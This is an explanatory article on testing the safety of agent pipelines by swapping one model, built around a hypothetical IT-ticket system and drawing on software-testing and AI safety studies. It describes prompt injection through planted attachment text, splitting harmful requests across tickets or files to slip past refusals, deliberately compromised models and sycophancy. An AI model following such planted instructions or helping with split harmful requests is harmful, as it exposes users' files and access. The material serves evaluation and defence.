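# Testing the safety of an agent pipeline by replacing one of its models

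## What is a component swap test, and where does the idea come from?

A language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text. An agent pipeline is a program that assigns jobs to one or more of these models and connects them to each other and to software tools, so that they can read files, run commands or send messages. A component swap test measures how much one of those models matters to the pipeline's safety. The tester replaces that model, leaves the rest of the program unchanged, runs both versions on the same tasks, and compares how often each behaves unsafely.

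People who run pipelines have to replace models fairly often, because a developer releases a new version, a cheaper model looks good enough for a routine job, or a provider withdraws an old one. It makes sense to test the new model inside the pipeline rather than only on its own, for instance by asking it what it would do in a series of risky situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model will behave the same way in both settings. For that assumption to hold, behaviour would have to stay the same across differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and the inputs alone are far larger and more complex inside an agent than in a questionnaire.

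### A running example

As a hypothetical example, a small company handles IT support tickets with a pipeline that has three roles, each filled by a model. The planner reads a ticket and writes a list of steps. The executor carries out the steps with tools that let it open and delete files, change who has access to a folder, and send email. The reviewer reads a log of what the executor proposes to make permanent, and approves or rejects it. Three different models could fill these roles, or the same model could fill all of them.

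The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is everything around the models. It includes the prompts that describe each job, the order in which the models act, the code that turns the executor's text into commands, the memory of earlier steps, and the format of the plan that the planner passes to the executor.

A task is one test case, here a ticket and its associated files and accounts. Most tasks are harmless, such as moving last year's invoices to an archive. Some are adversarial. For example, an outsider might have planted text in an attached document to get the executor to do something that isn't in the ticket. A run is one execution of the pipeline on one task. In this example, the tester scores a run as unsafe if the executor, without authority from the ticket, deletes a file, widens access to a folder or sends data out of the company. The unsafe rate is the share of runs scored as unsafe.

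Write $u(P, E, R)$ for the unsafe rate with models $P$, $E$ and $R$ as planner, executor and reviewer. Suppose the tester has 200 tasks and runs each five times, and 40 of the 1,000 runs are unsafe, a rate of 4%. The tester then puts a new model $E'$ in the executor role, repeats everything, and counts 90 unsafe runs, or 9%. The measured effect of the swap is

$$u(P, E', R) - u(P, E, R) = 0.09 - 0.04 = 0.05,$$

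or five percentage points. Some of that could be luck, because the same pipeline gives different results from one run to the next.

The tester changed one model and kept the prompts, tools, tickets, starting files, step limits and scoring rule the same, but the change can still affect the rest of the pipeline. If the tester had swapped the planner instead, the same executor would have read different plans, and the reviewer would have read different logs. Trying to remove all these effects would be a mistake, because a planner does most of its good or harm through what the executor makes of its plans. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that a fair comparison of models needs matched conditions, "not identical trajectories".

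*ClawSafety* (2026) compares five models inside one scaffold, OpenClaw. It kept the default system prompt and tool settings and changed only the address to which the scaffold sent its model requests. This is the simplest kind of component swap, because the agent has only one role for a model to fill.

Many comparisons of agents don't hold the rest of the system fixed. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, records that one agent offers its model no tools and another offers 35. If two agents differ in both scaffold and model, a comparison can't show which one caused a difference in behaviour. Even when only the model changes, the result depends on the scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares three models on several scaffolds each and concludes that the two effects do not separate cleanly, because the scaffold restricts which solutions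 are available and the model determines how well the agent uses them. The five points above therefore apply only to $E'$ in this ticket pipeline, and the same model might do better or worse in another.

### The oracle problem

Testers compare two versions because checking directly whether the new one behaves correctly requires knowing what correct behaviour is. Software testers call any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces back to 1978. A program that adds two numbers has an easy oracle. Many useful programs have none, including those that people write, in a phrase the survey quotes, "in order to determine the answer in the first place". When no other method works, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive.

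Programs built on language models make this worse. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to their open-ended output, which varies by chance. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) adds a practical reason. A team that trained its own model for a job used to need a large set of labelled examples, which it could also use for testing. A team that uses a ready-made model usually has none.

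When a user of the ticket pipeline asks for space to be freed on a shared drive, many different sets of deletions would be acceptable and many would not, and no one can write down the right one beforehand. The tester still has a partial oracle, because some outcomes are bad whatever the request was, such as the payroll file going to a stranger. Compiler testers likewise treat every crash as a failure. The scoring rule in the example is a list of outcomes that are always bad, so it will miss subtler harm, such as a deletion that loosely fit the request but that the user would never have wanted.

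Two older ideas from software testing deal with the missing oracle by comparing several outputs with each other instead of checking whether a single output is right.

### Differential testing

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes work at the computer maker DIGITAL on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The team wrote a generator that produced random programs in the language C. At its crudest, it produced strings of random characters, which rarely got past the outermost layer of a compiler. After several rounds of improvement, it produced valid programs that printed the values of their variables before exiting.

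The system then gave the same program to several compilers. If they all produced the same result, it threw the test away. If one crashed or went into an endless loop, or if the outputs differed, it kept the test as a possible bug. It then shortened the program automatically, with changes such as deleting a statement or simplifying a constant, for as long as the discrepancy remained. A typical test shrank from 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations, before a person looked at it. Bugs found this way included one compiler rejecting the legal expression `1==1==1` and another treating the condition `if (1.1)` as false.

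Nobody had to know the right output of a random program, because a disagreement between compilers was enough to show where to look. A disagreement did not always mean a bug, since the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two different outputs can both be correct. The team handled many of these cases by generating the suspicious program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarding the program if it broke the standard.

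McKeeman also mentions a use very close to a component swap. A company that retires an old compiler wants the new one to reproduce its behaviour because customers depend on it. Differential testing can flag every result that has changed, whether or not the old result was right. Barr and colleagues describe the same assumption behind regression testing, the routine re-testing of software after a change. The previous version serves as the oracle for whatever was supposed to stay the same.

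### Metamorphic testing

Differential testing needs a second program, but *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) showed how to test with only one. The tester runs the program and uses the result to construct another test, whose result must have a known relation to the first.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A program that computes sines returns −0.5365 for $\sin(12)$. Few people could tell whether that is right. But $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$, so the tester can run the program again on $\pi - 12$ and check that the two results match. The first run is the source test, the second is the follow-up test, and the rule connecting them is a metamorphic relation. If the relation fails, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true sine of 12.

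An example in the 1998 report shows why a correct answer can be a good place to start looking for errors. A program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, and correctly finds 25 at position 6. The tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, because a coding error makes it skip an element each time it moves to the upper half. The search for 25 still succeeded because the only element it skipped was 18.

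Relations don't have to be equalities. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. Satisfying a relation doesn't prove that a program is correct, since a program that returned zero for every input would pass the sine test.

### What carries over to agents

A swap test takes its basic approach from both methods. The tester gives the same tasks to two versions of the pipeline and compares the results, without knowing the ideal run for any task. McKeeman's way of sorting the results is useful here too. If the old executor was safe in all five runs of a ticket and the new one was unsafe in four, a person should read that ticket's logs first. However, McKeeman's system discarded tests on which a competitor's compiler crashed, because finding other companies' bugs was not the aim. A swap test should keep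 the tasks on which the old model was unsafe, or the tester will count only the ways in which the new model is worse.

The main difference from compiler testing is what a disagreement means. Two C compilers should agree exactly wherever the C standard defines the result. Language models will word their plans differently, open files in a different order, and sometimes choose different but equally sensible ways to do the job, and they have no equivalent standard that defines which differences are permitted. If the tester treated each difference as a candidate bug, nearly every run would be flagged. A swap test therefore scores each run under the safety rule first, then compares rates over many runs instead of single outputs.

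Metamorphic relations run into the same difficulty. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 cases in which a language model had violated a relation. Many were false alarms, mostly because of limits in applying such relations to natural language. The sine function satisfies exact identities, but the rule that a model should treat two sentences with the same meaning the same way is only roughly true. Barr and colleagues mention that randomness can be handled by checking a relation statistically, over many executions. A useful relation for a swap is also statistical. It constrains the rates of unsafe behavior, and the tester has to argue for it.

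### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

Suppose both executors had instead shown an unsafe rate of 4%. The two results might not be independent confirmation of each other. The best-known evidence against assuming independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986).

Knight and Leveson examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all versions run side by side, and the majority output wins. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then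 ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. Let $p_i$ be the failure rate of version $i$. If the versions failed independently, the probability that none fails on a given test would be $P_0 = \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, the probability that exactly one fails would be $P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$, and the probability that two or more fail would be $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured failure rates, two or more versions would fail together on about 127 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

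The programmers had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases on a machine with limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson limited their result to this one application, and concluded that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of the method, and former students objected that their own experiments had produced different results.

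*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a later analysis, written with Susan Brilliant, of the same programs. Testing by comparison can never expose a fault if every version gives the same wrong output whenever the fault causes a failure. But faults with identical failure behaviour were very rare among the student programs. Much more often, two faults overlapped on some inputs and caused separate failures on others, so enough tests would eventually produce a disagreement.

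That reassurance may not extend to programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 versions produced by coding agents, using 23 models from several developers and three programming languages. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 tests would have had joint failures, but 429 did. Of the 158 pairs in which the versions came from different agent systems and had each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many versions had made the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority of three.

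Similar patterns appear when models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often pick the same wrong answer, and do so more often when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

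None of these studies measured unsafe actions, and models that share a misconception about circles or Colombian law may not share a readiness to obey planted text. Still, models learn from overlapping data, so their safety weaknesses probably overlap too. In the ticket pipeline, two executors that both follow the outsider's instructions will show no difference on that task. A tester who reports only the difference between unsafe rates will miss this shared weakness, so the report also needs to include both rates.

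### Three questions a swap can answer

A tester might run exactly the same swap for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what counts as a good result.

*Is this replacement safe?* The company has a particular new executor in mind and wants to know whether to install it. It needs to know whether the new executor's unsafe rate is acceptable on tickets like those it actually gets, and how that rate compares with the old executor's. The prompts may have suited the old model, and the new one may handle them badly. Zhu and colleagues warn that putting a new model into a system designed around another may measure how well the model and system fit together more than it measures the model itself. That is fine for this decision, because the company will run that exact combination.

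To find out whether a role matters, the tester tries several models in that role, then does the same for another role. If the unsafe rate stays between 4% and 5% whichever model reviews, but ranges from 2% to 12% depending on which model executes, extra care is probably most useful with the executor. The tester should treat the flat result for reviewers with some caution, though. The candidate reviewers may all miss the same problems, or the executor may have proposed so few dangerous actions that even a very good reviewer had nothing to catch.

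*Does a safety result depend on one model?* Suppose the company has found that adding a reviewer halves the unsafe rate, and it wants to recommend the design to others, but all its runs used the same executor. To find out whether the benefit comes from the design or from that particular combination of models, the tester swaps the executor and measures the unsafe rate again, with and without the reviewer. The tester compares the size of the benefit, so the original finding could still hold even if the unsafe rate doubled. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, this is a test of robustness, and its conclusion extends only as far as the conditions the tester declared and tried. If the reviewer helps with four executors, that is decent evidence that it will help with a fifth from the same developers, but weaker evidence that it will help with one trained very differently.

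## What relations should hold when a model is replaced?

A metamorphic relation usually connects two inputs to the same program. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* writes it as an implication,

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)),$$

which means that if the inputs are related in one stated way, the outputs must be related in another. In the sine example, $x_2 = \pi - x_1$ implies $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$. A component swap changes the program $f$ instead of the input. The "if" part is then usually a fact about the two models, for instance that they are the same model, or that someone has deliberately compromised one of them. The "then" part is a statement about unsafe rates.

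*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* defines a relation as a necessary condition of correctness, so any violation indicates a fault. Relations for model swaps are rarely that strict. Two models can be equally good at IT support without being equally safe, so a company that wants the new model to be as safe as the old one is setting a requirement, and has to decide how large a difference to accept. It also has to know when the relation can be violated even when nothing is wrong with the new model.

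### From single outputs to rates

Suppose an employee files a ticket asking for access to a colleague's private folder, and nobody has approved it. The pipeline should refuse, however the employee words the request. A rule for single outputs would require the runs on the original ticket and a reworded one to have the same outcome. But if the pipeline refuses such requests 80% of the time regardless of wording, two independent runs will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The rule would then report a violation in about a third of pairs, even though the wording makes no difference.

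The same thing happens with real models. The study that gives the definition above took 99,099 groups of related tests that had violated a relation once, and ran each group nine more times. Only 28% violated the relation in all ten runs, and 38% did so in five or fewer. The study concludes that randomness is not a major concern, because most violations recur. That seems reasonable for finding bugs, since a tester can rerun anything suspicious, but it is less reassuring when comparing two models, because a difference of a few points may decide the result.

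Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, describes a way to test programs whose output varies between runs. The method predates language models, and Yoo credits it to Guderlei and Mayer. The tester runs the program $N$ times on the original input and $N$ times on the changed one, then statistically tests the hypothesis that both sets of results have the same mean. Yoo tried this on a program that makes random moves while searching for the best set of software features to build within a budget. Shuffling the list of features should not affect how good a set the program finds.

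For the folder ticket, the rule becomes

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le \delta,$$

where $r$ is the share of runs that end in a refusal, $x$ and $x'$ are the two wordings, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The tester writes 40 tickets of this kind, rewords each one, sets $\delta$ at five percentage points, and runs every version five times with each executor. With the old executor, the pipeline refuses 160 of the 200 original requests and 156 of the 200 reworded ones, a gap of two points. With the new executor it refuses 168 and 134, a gap of 17 points. A test that used only the original wording would have favoured the new executor, by 84% to 80%.

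A 90% confidence interval for the new executor's gap runs from about 10 to 24 points, so the new executor fails the rule. The old executor's interval runs from about −5 to 9, so its true gap could easily exceed the tolerance. Both intervals are calculated as if the runs were independent, but five runs of one ticket tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Yoo's procedure would pass the old executor anyway, because it passes a program whenever the statistical test finds no significant difference, and with few enough runs that would be true of almost any program.

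A safety rule should require evidence that replacing a model has not changed the safety rate by much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) meets this requirement with equivalence testing, which accepts two rates as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than a margin set beforehand. The experiment compared scaffolds rather than models, but the method applies directly to models. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, once through a plain call to the model and once through each of three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered a margin of two points in either direction before collecting the data. One scaffold, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered the safety score by 0.8 points. This difference was statistically significant, so it was probably real, but it was within the margin. Another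 scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points and failed the test.

By this standard, the old executor has neither passed nor failed. If its gap stayed at two points, the tester would need about 1,000 runs of each wording to show that the gap was within five points.

### Five rules for the ticket pipeline

The table applies this approach to five relations. The planner and reviewer stay the same throughout, so $u(E)$ is short for the unsafe rate with executor $E$. The tolerances are only examples. A company whose executor can delete payroll records would want tighter ones than a company whose executor can only send reminders.

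| Relation | Rule | Example tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A null swap changes nothing | $\lvert u(E_1) - u(E_2) \rvert \le \delta_0$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two batches of runs with the same model | 2 points |
| An equally capable model adds little risk | $u(E') - u(E) \le \delta$ | 2 points |
| Neither version does harm on harmless tasks | $h(E) \le \varepsilon$ and $h(E') \le \varepsilon$, where $h$ is the unsafe rate on harmless tasks | 0.5% |
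| Rewording or splitting a request does not change whether the pipeline refuses it | $\lvert r(x) - r(x') \rvert \le \delta_r$, with $E$ and again with $E'$ | 5 points |
| The test detects a compromised model | $u(E^*) - u(E) > \delta$, where $E^*$ is an executor that someone has deliberately made unsafe | 2 points |

The tester should set these numbers before seeing any results. Otherwise it is very tempting to see a three-point difference and then decide that it is acceptable.

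### The null swap and the safety margin

In a null swap, any difference between the two batches comes from chance or from a flaw in the set-up. If the true unsafe rate is 4% and each batch has 1,000 independent runs, the difference will exceed one percentage point by chance about a quarter of the time, and two points about once in 40. A one-point tolerance would raise too many false alarms. The rule can also fail because the first batch left files behind that changed the second, or because the provider sent some requests to a different model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model under test. The executor doesn't cause these flaws, but the tester needs to fix them before trusting any other comparison.

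Most companies will care most about the second rule. In the running example, the unsafe rate rose from 4% to 9%. Even allowing for chance, the increase is more than two percentage points, so the new executor fails.

The new executor might have failed for a reason that has little to do with how careful it is. Suppose the old executor got stuck on a third of the tickets and the new one finishes nearly all of them. The new one then has more opportunities to delete the wrong file, so its unsafe rate could rise even if each of its actions were slightly safer. "Equally capable" therefore has to mean equally capable at these tickets in this scaffold, and the tester has to measure the share of tickets each executor completes rather than rely on a general benchmark score. If completion rates differ, the company may still want to reject the new executor because the extra harm is real, but it shouldn't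 conclude that the model is reckless.

An average can also hide failures. One of Gringras's benchmarks measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the same questions, the scaffold that splits and recombines lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average would show almost no effect. Similarly, an executor that is three points safer with suspicious attachments and three points less safe with deletions could pass the overall rule, because that rule averages over different kinds of ticket. The tester should therefore also apply the margin separately to each kind of harm that matters.

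Applying the rule repeatedly can also let the unsafe rate rise with each replacement. If the company replaces its executor every few months, and each new model may be two points worse than the last, the unsafe rate could rise from 4% to 14% after five replacements without a single failed test. Comparing every new model with the original executor prevents this, as does an absolute ceiling on the unsafe rate.

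### Harmless tasks

The third rule sets a fixed tolerance for unsafe runs, regardless of how often the old executor produced them. If a ticket asks the pipeline to archive last year's invoices, nothing in the task calls for sending them to a stranger, so the new version shouldn't do it even if the old one did so equally often. The tolerance is above zero only because no finite test can establish a rate of exactly zero. For example, zero unsafe runs out of 600 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%.

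An executor that refuses every ticket satisfies this rule, which is another reason to measure completion. One of the benchmarks that Gringras used handles this problem by mixing 375 prompts that a model should answer with 125 that it should refuse, so a model that refused everything would score only 25%.

When an executor breaks the harmless-task rule, the cause may be an ambiguous ticket or a scoring error. For example, a ticket that asks the pipeline to "clear out the old intern accounts" may or may not cover the interns' files. If company policy includes the files but the scoring rule doesn't account for that policy, a correct deletion will be scored as unsafe. With a threshold as low as 0.5%, three or four ambiguous tickets can decide the result. A person should read every run scored as unsafe on a harmless task, which is practical because there should be very few of them.

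The test result also depends on whether the tester scores the final state or the actions that led to it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) checks only the final state, for instance whether the right passenger holds a confirmed reservation. This works well for task success, because an agent can reach a good result by many routes, but it isn't enough for safety. An executor could open a folder to everyone, copy what it needs and restore the old permissions, and the folder's final state would look correct. The scoring rule for the ticket pipeline therefore has to cover the log of actions too.

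### Rewording and splitting

The main reason to test several versions of a request is that a model may refuse one version and comply with an equivalent one. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues argue in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* that many ways of getting round a model's safety training work like this. A new executor may have learned to refuse different versions from the old one, as happened with the 40 folder tickets above.

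The largest body of evidence on rewording concerns ordinary language tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports a search of 1,024 papers that yielded 191 relations. Most require the output to stay equivalent after some change to the text. The study tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on 36 of these relations, including paraphrasing, adding typing errors and swapping in synonyms. It used four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and judging whether a review is positive, and produced 561,267 groups of related tests. On average the models violated a relation in 18% of groups, but the figure ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The rate varied less between models, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2.

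In their manual check, the researchers judged about 62% of the violations to be genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation. One program that was supposed to add a plausible misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so the model could reasonably answer differently. Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. The software they used, described in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), by default treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity score reaches 0.8. It sometimes classed "unknown" and a longer statement to the same effect as different answers. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across combinations of relation and task.

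A swap test can tolerate some false alarms because it compares two failure rates. If a program has garbled a ticket, both executors get the same garbled ticket, and the resulting false alarms partly cancel. The repeated runs support this. Of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, which suggests that they depend mostly on the text. At most 11% of those caused by a bad comparison did, so they depend more on what the model happened to write, and a new model with a different style could produce many more of them. *From Untestable to Testable* recommends rerunning the same relations whenever the model changes and watching for a shift in the failure rate. That is sound advice, but someone should read a sample of violations from both models before blaming the new one for an increase.

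Models also vary in how consistently they reason. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each. One version was the unchanged problem, as a check on random variation. Six others rephrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, or set it in an academic or a business context. The eighth added a contrast with another scenario, and they treat it as a control because it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. An answer counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05.

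The share of stable answers ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B. The model with the highest average score, Hermes-4-70B, was stable only 50.7% of the time, so a replacement that does better on the original problems may well be less stable. The paper reports that smaller models are more stable than larger ones, but its figures don't support this as a general rule. The smaller Qwen3 model was more stable than the larger one, but gpt-oss-20b was far less stable than gpt-oss-120b, which reached 64.5%. Each model answered each version only once, with a setting that makes output vary, and a change of style could alter the similarity score. Some of the instability is therefore noise, and 19 problems are too few to judge any one model reliably.

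Gupta tested how rewording affects tool-using agents on 20 tasks in areas such as travel booking and customer support. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of the original tasks and 88.1% of heavily changed versions, which included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. GPT-4o was 1.9 points behind Gemini on the original tasks and 0.6 points ahead on the changed ones. Each percentage comes from 160 runs, so the gaps are three runs and one run, and neither model was clearly better. The drop for both models is more convincing, but it shows that agents complete tasks less reliably after rewording, not that they do more harm.

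Splitting a request has produced more striking results in safety tests. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* (2026) divided harmful requests across several files and, in some conditions, had sub-agents read them. It tested five models under 11 conditions, which combined five ways of splitting with two arrangements of the agent. The results depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 had a mean score of 0.591 in one condition with sub-agents, where a higher score appears to mean more help with the harmful request. Gemma 4 was noticeably more helpful when it read the split files as a single agent, but scored near zero whenever there were sub-agents. Qwen3.6-Plus resisted in every condition. This is strong evidence for retesting the relation after each swap, because a pipeline that passed with Qwen3.6-Plus might fail badly with DeepSeek V3.2.

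Gemma 4's near-zero scores are harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the harmful request, or its sub-agents may have failed to put the pieces together. In the second case, a more capable replacement could be much less safe, and a tester who looked only at the scores would have no warning.

Splitting can also change the task. In Gringras's experiment, the scaffold that lost 7.3 points divided multiple-choice questions into parts and usually passed them on without the answer options, so the models were answering something closer to an open question. On otherwise identical items, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended forms changed the measured safety score by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two forms were scored differently. A tester who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the models had become less cautious, without knowing that the scaffold had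 left out the answer options.

In the ticket pipeline, the employee might send two tickets instead of one. The first asks for a new user group that includes the employee, and the second asks for that group to have access to the folder. Each request looks ordinary, so an executor that sees only one has no good reason to refuse. For split requests, the tester should count how often the employee ends up with access, as well as how often the pipeline refuses. If the employee often gets access, the pipeline has a fault even though no single model does, and showing the reviewer both tickets may fix it.

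### A deliberately compromised model

A new executor that passes the first four rules may be safe, or the tasks may be too easy and the scoring too lax to reveal a difference between any two models. The fifth rule checks whether the test can detect an unsafe model by substituting an executor deliberately made unsafe.

Software testers have long done something similar by planting bugs. Yoo made 96 altered copies of the search program, each with one small change to its code, to see which ones the statistical method would detect. Ten of the changes had no effect on what the program did, so no test could have found them. Another 22 made the program run forever, and a time limit was enough to catch those.

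A compromised model can also make no difference. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with pools of five benign models and added one malicious model to each. They made the malicious models in four general ways: giving them instructions, altering their internal activity, training them on bad answers, and rewarding bad behaviour. They tested the pools on ten datasets in four types of multi-model system, with two methods of each type. In the first type, a router picks one model to answer each question. In the second, models comment on each other's answers. The third combines the models' predictions for each next word, and the fourth merges the models into one.

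A malicious model lowered performance by an average of 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety, but the drop varied widely between systems. On a dataset that tests whether models decline requests they should decline, one router's score fell from 0.613 to between 0.168 and 0.302, depending on the kind of malicious model. A method that averages the models' predictions showed no average drop across the datasets, because each model has little influence on the result. A merging method that adds a model only if it improves performance also showed no average drop, because it mostly left the malicious model out.

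If a tester put a compromised model into either of those two systems and saw no change, the system might have contained the damage, or the test might be broken. In the ticket pipeline, a good reviewer could also contain the damage by rejecting every dangerous action that the compromised executor proposed. To tell these cases apart, the tester can count both the dangerous actions that the executor proposes and those that go through. If the first number rises sharply and the second doesn't, both the test and the reviewer are working.

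The choice of tasks can change the conclusion. On a second safety dataset, the same router's score rose from 0.515 to 0.777 when Yang and colleagues added the model trained by rewarding bad behaviour. A tester who relied on that dataset alone would have concluded that the compromised system was safer. However, the experiment added a sixth model instead of replacing one of the five, so the larger pool could account for part of any change.

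A test that catches an obviously compromised executor, such as one that emails out every file it opens, may still miss a five-point increase in the unsafe rate. The tester can make the check harder by using the compromised executor in only some of the runs. If it is unsafe in 54% of its runs, and the tester uses it in one run out of ten and the old executor in the rest, the expected unsafe rate is $0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 54\% = 9\%$, which is the same five-point increase as in the original swap. If the test misses this increase, the tester has no reason to trust it when it passes any other executor.

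### Can a pipeline pass by being consistently unsafe?

Metamorphic relations measure consistency, not safety. For example, a pipeline that grants every improper request for folder access, regardless of wording or executor, passes the fourth rule with a gap of zero.

The objection is right about that rule, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* gives an idea of how much such rules miss. Its datasets included correct answers, so it could check the model's answer to each original text. In about 27% of all groups, that answer was wrong but the relation held. In about 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations flagged only about a quarter of the groups that started from a wrong answer. Models that misunderstand a question often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way. In another 11% of groups, the original answer was right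 but the relation failed, usually because the model seemed to get the changed version wrong. Ordinary testing against the correct answers would have missed those errors.

So relations help find failures that the original tasks don't reveal, but they are weak evidence that a pipeline is safe. The objection applies less to the other rules in the table. The harmless-task rule sets an absolute limit, which a pipeline can't meet by doing the same harm every time. The rules for the replacement and for the compromised model use the partial oracle directly, because they depend on a score that counts particular bad outcomes. But even the replacement rule would let a company replace an executor that is unsafe in 40% of runs with one that is unsafe in 41%.

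For adversarial tickets, the tester should therefore add a limit that doesn't depend on the old model, such as requiring the pipeline to refuse at least 95% of improper access requests in every wording. Both executors in the worked example are well below that limit. The old one, at 80% and 78%, might well pass the wording rule with enough runs, but the company would still have good reason to stop using it.

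## What can be held fixed, and what changes anyway?

A rise in the unsafe rate after a swap can be attributed to the new model only if everything else under the tester's control stayed the same. This is hard to ensure because the model's provider runs part of the system and some settings exist for only one of the two models. Even in a perfectly controlled test, the two models soon receive different input, because each model's input includes text it wrote earlier.

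### What to pin and record

The table lists what the tester of the ticket pipeline should keep the same for both executors, and what to record so that others can repeat the test. A tool schema is the description of a tool that the model receives, with the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how the model picks each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

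| Hold fixed | Record |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text each role receives, including anything the scaffold adds |
| Tool schemas | Every description and input format, and the format of the results |
| Model version | The exact model name, the service that supplied it, and the date of each run |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and similar settings, and whether the service accepted them |
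| Token limits | The limits on input, reasoning and output, and how often runs hit them |
| Provider-side filters | Each blocked request, counted separately from refusals by the model |
| Environment state | A copy of the files, accounts, permissions and memory, restored before every run |

Anthropic's instructions for moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 use model names that end in a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. A name without a date may later point to a different version. But even with an exact name, the settings that reach the model can change. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many developers, ignored one of the settings for how hard Claude models should reason until June 22, 2026, when it began passing that setting on for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A tester who sent identical requests to one executor the week before and the other the week after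 could have compared default effort with high effort. Alternating between the two executors over the same period avoids this.

Providers may also run filters that block a request or a reply. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that their security scores for closed models typically include such safeguards, whereas they directly tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists real-time cyber safeguards among the changes in that model. The company usually can't switch a filter off, and it doesn't need to if it will use the model through the same provider. But the result then describes the model together with its filter, and may not hold if the company later gets the model from another provider.

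The environment includes any notes the old executor kept about earlier tickets. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, answer questions about 48 invented histories. Each model worked from its own notes and from the other's. Switching to the other model's notes raised accuracy by 9.91 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.28 in the other. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead, the switch hardly changed accuracy. The tester therefore has to decide whether the new executor starts with the old one's notes, as it would after a real upgrade, or with notes of its own.

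### Settings that only one model has

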